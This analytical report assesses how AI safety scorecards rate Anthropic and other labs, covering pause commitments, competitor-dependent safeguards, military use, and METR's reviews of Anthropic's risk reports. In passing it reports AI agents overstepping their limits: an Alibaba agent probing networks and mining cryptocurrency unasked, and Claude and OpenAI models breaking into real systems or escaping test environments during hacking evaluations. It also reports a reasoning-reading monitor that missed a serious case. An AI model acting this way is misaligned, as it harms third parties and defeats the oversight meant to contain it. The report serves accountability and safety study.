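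SaferAI also wants companies to look for dangers that aren't on anyone's list. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies scored near zero on this because their frameworks start from fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute found the same gap in Anthropic's newer RSP and Frontier Compliance Framework, neither of which sets out how the company will look for new kinds of risk before it releases a model. Anthropic relies on expert advice, published research, its own safety research, and what it learns from incidents and from monitoring released models.

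An incident at Alibaba shows what a fixed list of tests can miss. During a routine training run, an AI agent began probing internal networks and diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency without being told to do either. A firewall, rather than the research team, detected the activity.

### The marginal-risk clause and the final decision

A marginal-risk clause lets a company relax its safeguards if competitors already create the same danger. Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader. According to GovAI, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also have to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to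 the US government.

Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could let standards slip across the whole industry. Suppose three companies have similar clauses and one drops a safeguard. The second can drop it too because the risk already exists, and the third then has two examples to cite. Each company adds only a little risk compared with the others, but all three end up less safe.

Under versions 2.2 and 3, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether Anthropic's safety case is good enough to go ahead. The chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position. Version 3.0 lets the same two people propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve. SaferAI gives marks for independent oversight because it helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety in other dangerous industries.

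### "Detection is not prevention"

Anthropic's worst grade from the Future of Life Institute is a D+ in Existential Safety, although no company did better. The institute reports that reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

Several reviewers also said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and risking an irreversible loss of control. More safety research alone would not answer that criticism, because the reviewers object to what the companies are building and how fast.

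Another reviewer objected to interpretability as a main safety strategy. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, partly in the hope of spotting dangerous goals. The reviewer made three points:

- "Detection is not prevention." Finding a dangerous goal in a model doesn't stop the model from acting on it.
- Interpretability deals with "most" problems rather than all of them, and a single missed problem could be catastrophic.
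- It concentrates on the inside of the model and ignores how people use it and what it has access to.

The first point is weaker than it sounds, because a company that finds a problem can retrain the model or hold it back. But finding problems only helps if the company is willing to act on them, perhaps while customers depend on the model and a competitor is about to release a better one.

Anthropic does use preventive measures, such as classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. But these protect against people misusing the model, and the reviewers in this domain worry mostly about the model itself.

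The criticism fits version 3.0's treatment of sabotage by AI systems quite well. Anthropic itself plans to publish information about its models' abilities and tendencies, how it monitors the models, and the overall risk. Preventive steps, such as limiting what each model can reach inside the company, appear only in its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for sabotage but says it can't guarantee this, so its practice may be better than its written commitments.

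### Outside audits and human trials

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) marked Anthropic down on Risk Assessment because no independent party had audited its safety tests. On FLI's grading scale, an A includes strong independent review, a B includes limited external review, and a C has little external input, so a company with excellent internal tests can still struggle to get above a C+.

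Anthropic does let outsiders test its models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested unreleased versions of Opus 4.7 for hacking ability and for signs of misalignment, which means pursuing aims the developer didn't intend. The institute could read the model's full written reasoning during the misalignment tests. But it was the only outside tester of the model in FLI's evidence on external testing, compared with at least five for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic can also review what the institute publishes and request redactions.

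An auditor would instead check whether Anthropic ran its own tests properly and drew reasonable conclusions from them, including the officer's judgment that Opus 4.7 couldn't replace senior researchers. Version 3's external reviews of Risk Reports could cover part of this, but Anthropic only has to commission them in certain cases.

FLI's reviewers also marked Anthropic down for a lack of human uplift trials, but this depended partly on which model FLI assessed. Anthropic ran no such trial for Opus 4.7, the model assessed in the Summer 2026 edition, but it had run two for the previous model, Opus 4.6. One tested whether the model could act as an expert biologist, and the other measured how much it helped people with doctorates on a difficult virology task.

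Anthropic had some reason not to repeat these trials for every release, since they take time and Opus 4.7 was a modest update. But the company wasn't sure whether Opus 4.7 had crossed its lower weapons threshold, which is about how much a model helps people who have basic training. A trial with such people would have been the most direct way to find out.

### Military work

Reviewers marked Anthropic down in Current Harms for what they called "questionable military engagements". The Future of Life Institute separates official contracts and company announcements, which are well documented, from press reports, some of which are unverified or disputed.

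In November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. In June 2025 it launched models for national security customers that "refuse less" when working with classified material. A month later it received a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

The most serious allegation is much less certain. According to FLI's evidence sheet, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, killed 175 to 180 people, most of them girls aged seven to twelve. FLI cites Washington Post reporting that Claude may have been involved in the targeting, through a military system that Anthropic worked on with Palantir. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this. When FLI finished collecting evidence in June 2026, the US military was still investigating, and the causes of the strike and responsibility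 for it were still disputed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a June 2026 interview that he did not know how the military had used Claude. He said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic says that its national security work helps democracies defend themselves and that the government, not a private company, makes military decisions.

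Anthropic does prohibit two uses of its models, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It says today's AI is not reliable enough to control such weapons. In February 2026 it refused a Pentagon contract that would have allowed any lawful use of its models. The Pentagon then named Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never applied to an American company, and ordered commanders to remove the company's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued, calling this illegal retaliation.

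Anthropic lost a major customer over these limits, which is good evidence that it takes them seriously. But the limits don't cover the use alleged at Minab, in which AI helps choose targets and a person approves them, so a company can keep both promises and still contribute to a terrible mistake.

The effect of military work on Anthropic's grade is hard to judge. FLI says reviewers explicitly weighed such work only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral also have defence partnerships. The grading scale for this domain covers safety failures, resistance to attacks and control of serious harms, but includes no guidance on how to count a military contract. Anthropic still got the best grade of the nine companies, so the deduction was probably modest.

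### What Anthropic promised about pausing

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this to mean the company would pause if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever its competitors did.

The marginal-risk clause, which appeared in a footnote, weakened the promise. GovAI concludes that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Even Anthropic omits this condition in version 3.0, where it says its earlier policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

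Version 3.0 removed the general promise. Anthropic still commits to some safeguards regardless of its competitors, mainly by keeping its ASL-3 protections. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay a model only in certain situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay if necessary? |
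|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | To match or exceed their overall level of safety | Yes |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
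| A competitor with weak safeguards is close behind | Nothing beyond its basic commitments | No promise |

"Highly capable" here means able to double the pace of AI progress or something comparable, so the promises to delay don't apply to less capable models. The last row is also the situation in which pausing would be hardest for Anthropic and commercial pressure would be strongest. GovAI adds that it's unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its basic commitments.

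Before the change, according to GovAI, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on all developers together. If it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

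The old policy also gave staff an incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger a pause or very expensive safeguards. Under version 3, Anthropic can admit that a model is dangerous without having to pause.

GovAI's analysts disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They also thought the new Risk Reports partly made up for the loss. But they noted that a pause would have shown governments the danger was serious, and that reporting high risk while carrying on won't have the same effect.

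The main argument depends on whether the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers. Falling behind could do real harm if Anthropic's research and example make other companies much more careful, but a pause would do little harm if Anthropic's main effect is to add another strong competitor to the race. Anthropic has a strong financial interest in believing that its presence makes the world safer, and every other developer can make the same argument about itself.

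The argument from honesty is stronger, but it only supports dropping a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. Anthropic could still have committed to more in its place. GovAI suggests minimum staffing for safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Neither would put Anthropic far behind its competitors.

### Did the retreat weaken other companies' frameworks?

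One Future of Life Institute reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". If this means other companies weakened their promises because Anthropic did, the dates only partly support it. The institute says OpenAI's framework also allows changes based on what competitors do, but that version dates from April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change. Google DeepMind and Meta, which reviewers also criticised for backing away from pausing, published new versions in April 2026. Anthropic could have influenced those, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

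The reviewer may instead have meant that all such promises are now less believable, which is easier to defend. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If the company with the best safety grades drops its central promise when keeping it looks like too great a sacrifice, people have less reason to trust similar promises from anyone else.

### Why the framework grade rose anyway

Despite this criticism, Anthropic's Safety Frameworks grade rose from a C+ to a B- in Summer 2026, though the gain may have been as small as 0.05.

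The most likely explanation is that the panel had more to credit. Reviewers called Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the five published by companies and praised its definitions, risk tiers and outside reviews. They could also consider the Frontier Compliance Framework, which fills some gaps in the RSP and probably appeared too late for the winter panel.

Some of this credit may have gone to things that weren't new. In its evidence sheet, FLI called the yearly outside compliance review a positive change from previous commitments, but version 2.2 already included one.

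Since reviewers choose their own weights, other improvements could also easily outweigh the loss of the pause commitment. If a reviewer weighs the domain's four indicators equally, lowers one by 0.7 because of the pause change, and raises each of the other three by 0.3 for the new material, the grade still rises by 0.05. A reviewer who had never believed Anthropic would pause might have lowered that indicator by even less.

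Changes to the panel could also explain a small gain, since one new reviewer can shift the average of so few grades.

FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers who criticised the retreat lowered their grades, or how much higher Anthropic would have scored if it had kept its promise. FLI could help answer these questions by publishing the grades of the reviewers who served on both panels, or by asking one panel to grade the old and new policies side by side.

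## How well do the scores track safe conduct?

The scorecards are a fair guide to what AI companies promise and publish, but a weaker one to how safely they act. The three main ones all put Anthropic first, but they share some evidence and rely on the same company documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. Evidence that came out between July and November 2026 suggests that Anthropic's public record looked better than its practice in some respects, though it doesn't show that any competitor is safer.

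### What outside graders can't check

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) relies mainly on what companies disclose, so it can't easily tell whether a company that says little about a risk is also doing little about it. For example, companies rarely reveal what they spend on protecting their models from theft, so FLI looks instead at how they assess their models' hacking abilities. A company could assess those abilities well and still have poor security.

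FLI chooses indicators that show real differences between companies. Its survey fills some of the gaps, but mostly for companies willing to answer it, such as Anthropic.

Openness can also hurt a company. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists some of the mistakes Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report, including agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources and a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour. A rival that made the same mistakes and kept quiet would lose marks for openness but avoid criticism for the mistakes.

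A different problem with SaferAI is that it takes written commitments at face value. Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices they think companies should document publicly. A low score therefore means the framework, as written, probably describes inadequate risk management. They accept that detailed promises can expose a company to legal liability, but say this exposure is part of the accountability frameworks should provide.

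That reply is more convincing for low scores than for high ones. Stelling and colleagues concede that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation. Companies can also withdraw a promise once it becomes inconvenient. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published a month later, left those thresholds out.

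Anthropic's SaferAI score still includes credit for the pause promise that the company has since weakened. In its Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It based this on Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, whose leaders' public messages didn't match the companies' commercial behavior or lobbying.

### Having a process and having a good one

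SaferAI mostly rewards companies for having a process. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could therefore earn marks for outside audits even if its auditors lack expertise or independence. They say graders would need internal documents and data on how well safeguards perform to judge quality.

In September 2026, Anthropic published data on whether its monitoring systems would have caught its models' misbehaviour in cybersecurity tests. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. A second set, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious case because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless. A grader who knew only that Anthropic monitored its models couldn't have told the two systems apart.

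FLI's reviewers are free to judge quality, but they work from the same limited evidence. FLI describes good results on safety benchmarks as a floor. One reviewer said the Current Harms domain was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and FLI agrees that the domain probably understates those harms. FLI lists wrongful deaths, AI-associated psychosis and the concentration of power among the harms that benchmarks don't capture well.

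Judging quality also makes the scores more subjective. SaferAI's researchers reviewed one another's scores until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores more consistent, but it doesn't show that a different team would give the same ones.

FLI acknowledges that its reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't check those judgments the way they can check SaferAI's.

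### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Five companies appear on all three main scorecards. Their places below are among those five only.

| Company | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | FLI, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1st) | 27% (1st) | 2.66 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 17% (3rd) | 2.28 (2nd) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4th) | 21% (2nd) | 2.01 (3rd) |
| Meta | 21% (3rd) | 5% (4th) | 1.32 (4th) |
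| xAI | 16% (5th) | 3% (5th) | 0.65 (5th) |

All three ratings put Anthropic first and xAI last, and differ only in how they rank the companies in between. The order of Meta and Google DeepMind varies mainly because SaferAI grades only written frameworks, while the other two ratings also count research and testing.

SaferAI's order is sensitive to how its four dimensions are weighted. In the marks from Stelling and colleagues, Meta leads Google DeepMind by one point on risk identification, six on risk analysis and four on governance, but trails by seven on risk treatment. The dimensions have equal weight, so Meta leads by one point overall. A reader who cares most about safeguards, which fall under risk treatment, would put Google DeepMind ahead using the same marks.

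The choice of what to grade doesn't fully explain the difference, though. One of the Future of Life Institute's six domains also covers safety frameworks and uses SaferAI's indicators, yet its panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Both companies published new frameworks in April 2026, after SaferAI finished this assessment, which may account for the difference. The panel may also have weighed the same strengths differently. The two grades are adjacent, so the underlying scores could be almost equal.

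### Three scorecards with shared evidence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) takes a list of indicators from SaferAI, and says SaferAI's team also provided the evidence it had collected on companies' frameworks, which FLI used to build its own evidence base. For the Existential Safety domain, FLI uses AI Lab Watch's record of technical safety research and adds newer work and companies that the site didn't cover. FLI's panel does all the grading, but an omission in the evidence FLI takes from another group could affect a company's result on both groups' scorecards.

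This borrowing doesn't explain why Anthropic leads the index. The two domains make up a third of the overall score. On the other four, Anthropic's average, inferred from letter grades, is at least 2.82, compared with less than 2.58 for OpenAI and less than 2.50 for Google DeepMind.

A more basic problem is that all three scorecards rely on documents that Anthropic wrote. If its policies and model reports give too favourable a picture, all three scores will probably be too high. The graders also use overlapping evidence and have similar ideas about what safety requires, so they were much more likely to agree on a leader than if each had picked one of the five companies at random. Random picks would all match only once in 25 tries.

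Two university-led studies are further removed from this group. The one on White House commitments ranked Anthropic second, and the one on transparency ranked it fourth. These studies measured different things, so they don't refute the other rankings, but they do suggest that Anthropic's first place depends partly on criteria that people worried about catastrophic risk would choose.

### Could the graders be biased?

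The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns on AI risk, and low grades support its argument that companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves. FLI also gives companies credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing its October 2025 superintelligence statement. FLI says the statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable.

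The endorsement is arguably worth counting, since it shows whether a company publicly accepts limits on its most dangerous work. But a company might reject the statement because it thinks a ban would be unworkable, and still be careful with its own models. A third indicator covers whether a company's leaders acknowledge catastrophic risks and discuss them publicly. Companies that consider these risks remote will tend to lose marks for that opinion, whatever they do in practice.

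These indicators can affect the ranking only slightly. All three are in Information Sharing, which has ten indicators and counts for a sixth of the total. If reviewers weigh the ten equally, moving one from an F to an A adds about 0.07 to a company's overall score, and moving all three adds 0.2, which is less than Anthropic's 0.38 lead over OpenAI. The effect on letter grades could be larger, because Anthropic is 0.04 short of a B-.

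FLI says it chose its reviewers for their expertise and because they had no conflicts of interest. Some are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, which advocates AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a prominent public statement on AI risk. Their views may make them stricter about extreme risks than a panel of consumer-safety specialists would be. That would lower most companies' grades but probably favour those that take extreme risks seriously, including Anthropic.

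FLI also has a tie to Anthropic through Jaan Tallinn, an FLI co-founder who led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021, according to the company's announcement at the time. Tallinn isn't on the grading panel, but FLI's staff choose the indicators and compile the evidence, so bias could enter even if the panelists have no conflicts. The panel's criticism of Anthropic over pausing and military work counts against strong favouritism. A milder bias would be hard to detect while the individual grades are secret.

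### What METR found with more access

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has seen material from Anthropic that the raters haven't. It has reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

METR (2026) published the first of these in May. It found that the February report's section on AI automating research didn't adequately support its conclusion about catastrophic risk. METR then prepared an updated review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make. The May review is the only one discussed here that came out before FLI stopped collecting evidence on June 3.

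The next review, in October, dealt with misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It adds that if the models were misaligned, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the harm.

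Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk as of July 2026 was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

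The reviewers had better access than the scorecard graders, but it was still modest. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, but it made no redactions. METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic left out of the public report. Scorecard graders who see only the public evidence would therefore tend to overrate that monitoring.

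METR also found that the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to pose a greater one. Scorecards give most of their marks for things like safeguards, oversight and openness, so a company could keep the same policies and grade while a more powerful model made it much more dangerous.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on far more non-public data. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. This supports the scorecards' complaint about vague thresholds, since well-informed people still couldn't settle whether the models had crossed this one.

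Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning either. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but it says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

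Some critics also doubt METR's independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, announced that he was joining METR. These ties are a reason to be more sceptical when METR agrees with Anthropic, but they make its criticisms more credible, because friendly reviewers have less reason to exaggerate a company's faults.

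### The 2026 cybersecurity-test incidents

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into three real organisations' systems while being tested for hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. The models were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products.

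The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case on August 4. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, and the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

At least two of the four incidents Anthropic disclosed happened before FLI's June 3 cutoff, one in January and at least one in April. FLI couldn't have counted them, because Anthropic didn't find the first three until late July and the fourth until August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the incidents either. A grade based on known problems can therefore leave out a lot, even when the company isn't hiding anything.

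The incidents also cast doubt on the Future of Life Institute's judgment, in its Summer 2026 edition, that Anthropic's tests for scheming and misalignment were "solid". One of the incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, the model that the institute had assessed. Anthropic wrote in September that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Its tests may still have been better than most competitors', but they missed an important kind of failure.

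Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it said they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and that the models had believed they were in a simulation. By August 31, it also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, it said it should have avoided such strong claims about what the models believed, because its only evidence was what they wrote.

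The July account was probably an honest mistake, since Anthropic was trying to disclose the incidents quickly. But FLI assumes that companies' official reports are truthful, and a panel grading in August would have seen only the more flattering version. Anthropic also gave that version to Congress in a letter it later walked back, according to a critic's list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better.

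None of this shows that Anthropic should rank below its competitors. Earlier in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as the second major AI lab to report such a case that month. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) considers the OpenAI incident more severe, but thinks it is "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic hasn't had one as bad.

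The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly a company searches. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs and later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A company that never searched would have nothing to report and could look safer. The misbehaviour occurred in an unusual setting, where the models had been told to attack a target. Anthropic thinks such misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and says the safeguards on its released products would provide further protection.

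Newer models also behaved better. In a simulation of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so roughly 30% of the time. A grade based on one model can therefore be out of date within months.

FLI already has an indicator for serious incidents and how companies respond to them. In Summer 2026, reviewers credited Alibaba with properly addressing an incident of its own. The next panel could mark Anthropic down for the break-ins and for tests that failed to predict them, but give it credit for searching its records, notifying the affected organisations and correcting its first account. Each reviewer will decide how much the response makes up for the harm.

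## What does a C+ leader say about the industry?

Every other company scored lower than Anthropic, and the typical company did much worse. In SaferAI's study, the median score was 18%, about half of Anthropic's 34%, and eight of the twelve companies got 20% or less. In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, Z.ai had the median score of the nine companies, 0.88 (a D-), and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

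The leader's C+ has at least three possible explanations. The industry may be unsafe, the graders may expect too much of a young field, or the scorecards may mostly measure paperwork. SaferAI's figures help tell these apart because they show which marks at least one company has already earned.

### What companies could copy from each other

Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score of an imaginary company that matched the best mark any company got on each criterion. Anthropic is 66 points short of a perfect score. It could gain 17 of those points by adopting commitments that its peers have already put in writing, but no company has earned the other 49.

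| Dimension | Median | Anthropic | Peer ceiling | Points Anthropic could copy | Points nobody has reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 26% | 47% | 5.25 | 13.25 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 21% | 28% | 1.75 | 18 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% | 54% | 3.25 | 11.5 |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% | 75% | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 51% | 17 | 49 |

The last two columns are in points of the overall score, in which each dimension counts for a quarter.

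Anthropic has the most to copy in governance, even though it leads the industry there. These are some of the practices, in governance and security, on which another company did better:

| Practice | Best mark | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A management committee for AI risk | G42, 90% | 0% |
| Security measures against theft of the model | Amazon, 74% | 40% |
| Senior executives formally responsible for risks | Microsoft, 75% | 50% |
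| Emergency procedures, including regular drills | NVIDIA, 75% | 50% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | 25% |

None of these companies is among the five that SaferAI considers leaders in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Companies outside that group have the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that companies under less pressure to keep their promises can make more ambitious ones.

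The second explanation is plausible for a promise to stop developing a very dangerous model, since Naver or G42 may never build one. It explains committees and drills less well, because they take a company's time and money as soon as it sets them up.

On the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic could gain less by copying other companies, at least at the level of whole domains. A company that matched the best grade in each of the six domains would score less than 2.73, barely above Anthropic's 2.66. Scores for individual indicators would probably show more that Anthropic could learn from other companies.

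### Practices not adopted and practices not yet invented

The gap between the median and the ceiling is 55 points in governance but 11 in risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues think the two gaps may be different problems.

Companies may simply not be adopting governance practices that already exist. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, internal auditors and board committees on risk, and an AI company can set up the same things. The methods for risk analysis, however, may not exist yet. Nobody has an established way to estimate how likely a new AI model is to contribute to a catastrophe, or how much a given safeguard reduces that chance.

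Safeguards show a similar pattern. The peer ceiling is 74% for securing models against theft, where companies can use methods from ordinary cybersecurity, but 40% for preventing misuse of a released model.

However, the 28% ceiling for risk analysis looks too low. It is the same as OpenAI's score in that dimension, although other companies beat OpenAI on several of the criteria. For example, G42 got 90% for describing how secure a model must be at each level of ability, while OpenAI got 10%. A company with the best mark on every criterion would therefore score above 28%.

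A simple average of the best marks puts the ceiling for risk analysis at roughly 40%, though the true figure depends on SaferAI's weights. A 40% ceiling there would raise the overall ceiling to about 54%. Anthropic's shortfall would then split into about 20 points it could gain by copying other companies and 46 that no company has reached. Risk analysis would still have the lowest ceiling, but more of its weakness would come from companies not adopting their peers' existing practices.

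Some of the points that no company has earned don't require new research. For example, a company could decide to promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. OpenAI's first framework included a team to look for new categories of risk, yet no company now scores above 10% on searching for them.

Any company could easily state a risk tolerance, such as SaferAI's example of a chance below 1% per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. Showing that a model stays within the limit is harder, and a company may not want to publish a number that it can't yet defend.

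### Three explanations for the low scores

SaferAI's standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational one to show how far AI companies fall short of what people expect of other dangerous industries. They argue that regulators, investors and the public may want the same assurance from an AI company as from an airline or a nuclear plant.

They also point out that older industries improved their safety gradually by learning from accidents. AI companies may not get that chance, because some AI accidents could be global or irreversible, and models can improve faster than safeguards.

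These are good reasons for a high standard, but a low score doesn't measure danger. A company could do everything anyone currently knows how to do and still score well below 100%.

The standard's difficulty also explains only part of the shortfall, at most the 49 points above the peer ceiling. The median company is 82 points short of full marks, and 33 of those points are for commitments that some other company has already made. The difficulty of the standard could therefore explain at most about 60% of the median company's shortfall and about three-quarters of Anthropic's. Even the points below the ceiling may be hard to earn, since a practice that works at one company may not work at another.

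How strict a standard should be also depends on what a safety framework is for. Flexible wording is useful if the framework mainly helps a company learn, because the company can change its methods as it finds out what works, but makes it hard for outsiders to hold the company to the framework. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are better suited to learning. Lawmakers increasingly treat them as a way to hold companies accountable, which makes the stricter standard more appropriate than it was in 2023.

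SaferAI's results partly reflect how companies document their safety work, since SaferAI grades only documents. The other two main scorecards also gave their top company modest marks, but they rely heavily on company documents too, so they can't show how much of the problem is documentation.

Most companies haven't written down the commitments missing from their frameworks, although SaferAI publishes suggestions for every criterion. If these commitments were a mere formality, a company could add them and raise its score within weeks. Companies probably hold back because written commitments have consequences, such as legal liability or less freedom to keep up with a competitor. A gap in a framework is therefore some evidence of what a company doesn't want to be held to.

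Whether the low scores show that the industry is unsafe depends on what "unsafe" means. They don't show that today's models are likely to cause a catastrophe. The risk can be low mainly because the models aren't capable enough to cause one, as METR found at Anthropic.

The scores are much better evidence that companies are unprepared for more dangerous models. SaferAI's median mark for measures against losing control of a model is 6%. The Future of Life Institute failed six of the nine companies it graded on existential safety. Risk will stay low only if safeguards keep up with the models.

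### Standards that depend on competitors

One reason to doubt that safeguards will keep up is that several companies have tied theirs to what competitors do. These are the provisions in the versions that SaferAI graded:

| Company | How competitors' conduct matters |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It may lower its safeguards if a competitor develops the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection |
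| OpenAI | It may judge its safeguards against competitors' practices |
| Google DeepMind | It may justify a release by how little risk it adds relative to competitors |
| Meta | A model crosses its threshold only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |

Google DeepMind added its provision in version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, all four companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and some cited conditions about competitors.

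Meta's wording shows how such a rule can restrain only the first company to build a dangerous model. If a competitor has already released a model that can plan a devastating cyberattack, an equally capable model from Meta wouldn't "uniquely" enable the attack, so it may not cross the threshold.

Small additions can also build up. If five companies in turn each release a model that adds 10% to the existing risk, each can truthfully say that its own contribution is small, but the total risk ends up 61% higher. A fixed limit on total risk would eventually stop the sequence, while a limit on each company's addition might never do so.

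The companies counter that acting alone achieves little, and this is a serious argument. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. If those competitors are only a few months behind, a pause by the leader delays the danger by a few months and may send its customers to a less careful company.

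This argument is strongest for long pauses and very expensive safeguards. It isn't a reason for a company to avoid hiring an internal auditor or saying how much risk it accepts, since neither would make it lose the race. It also assumes that nobody would follow a company that stopped, which is hard to know in advance.

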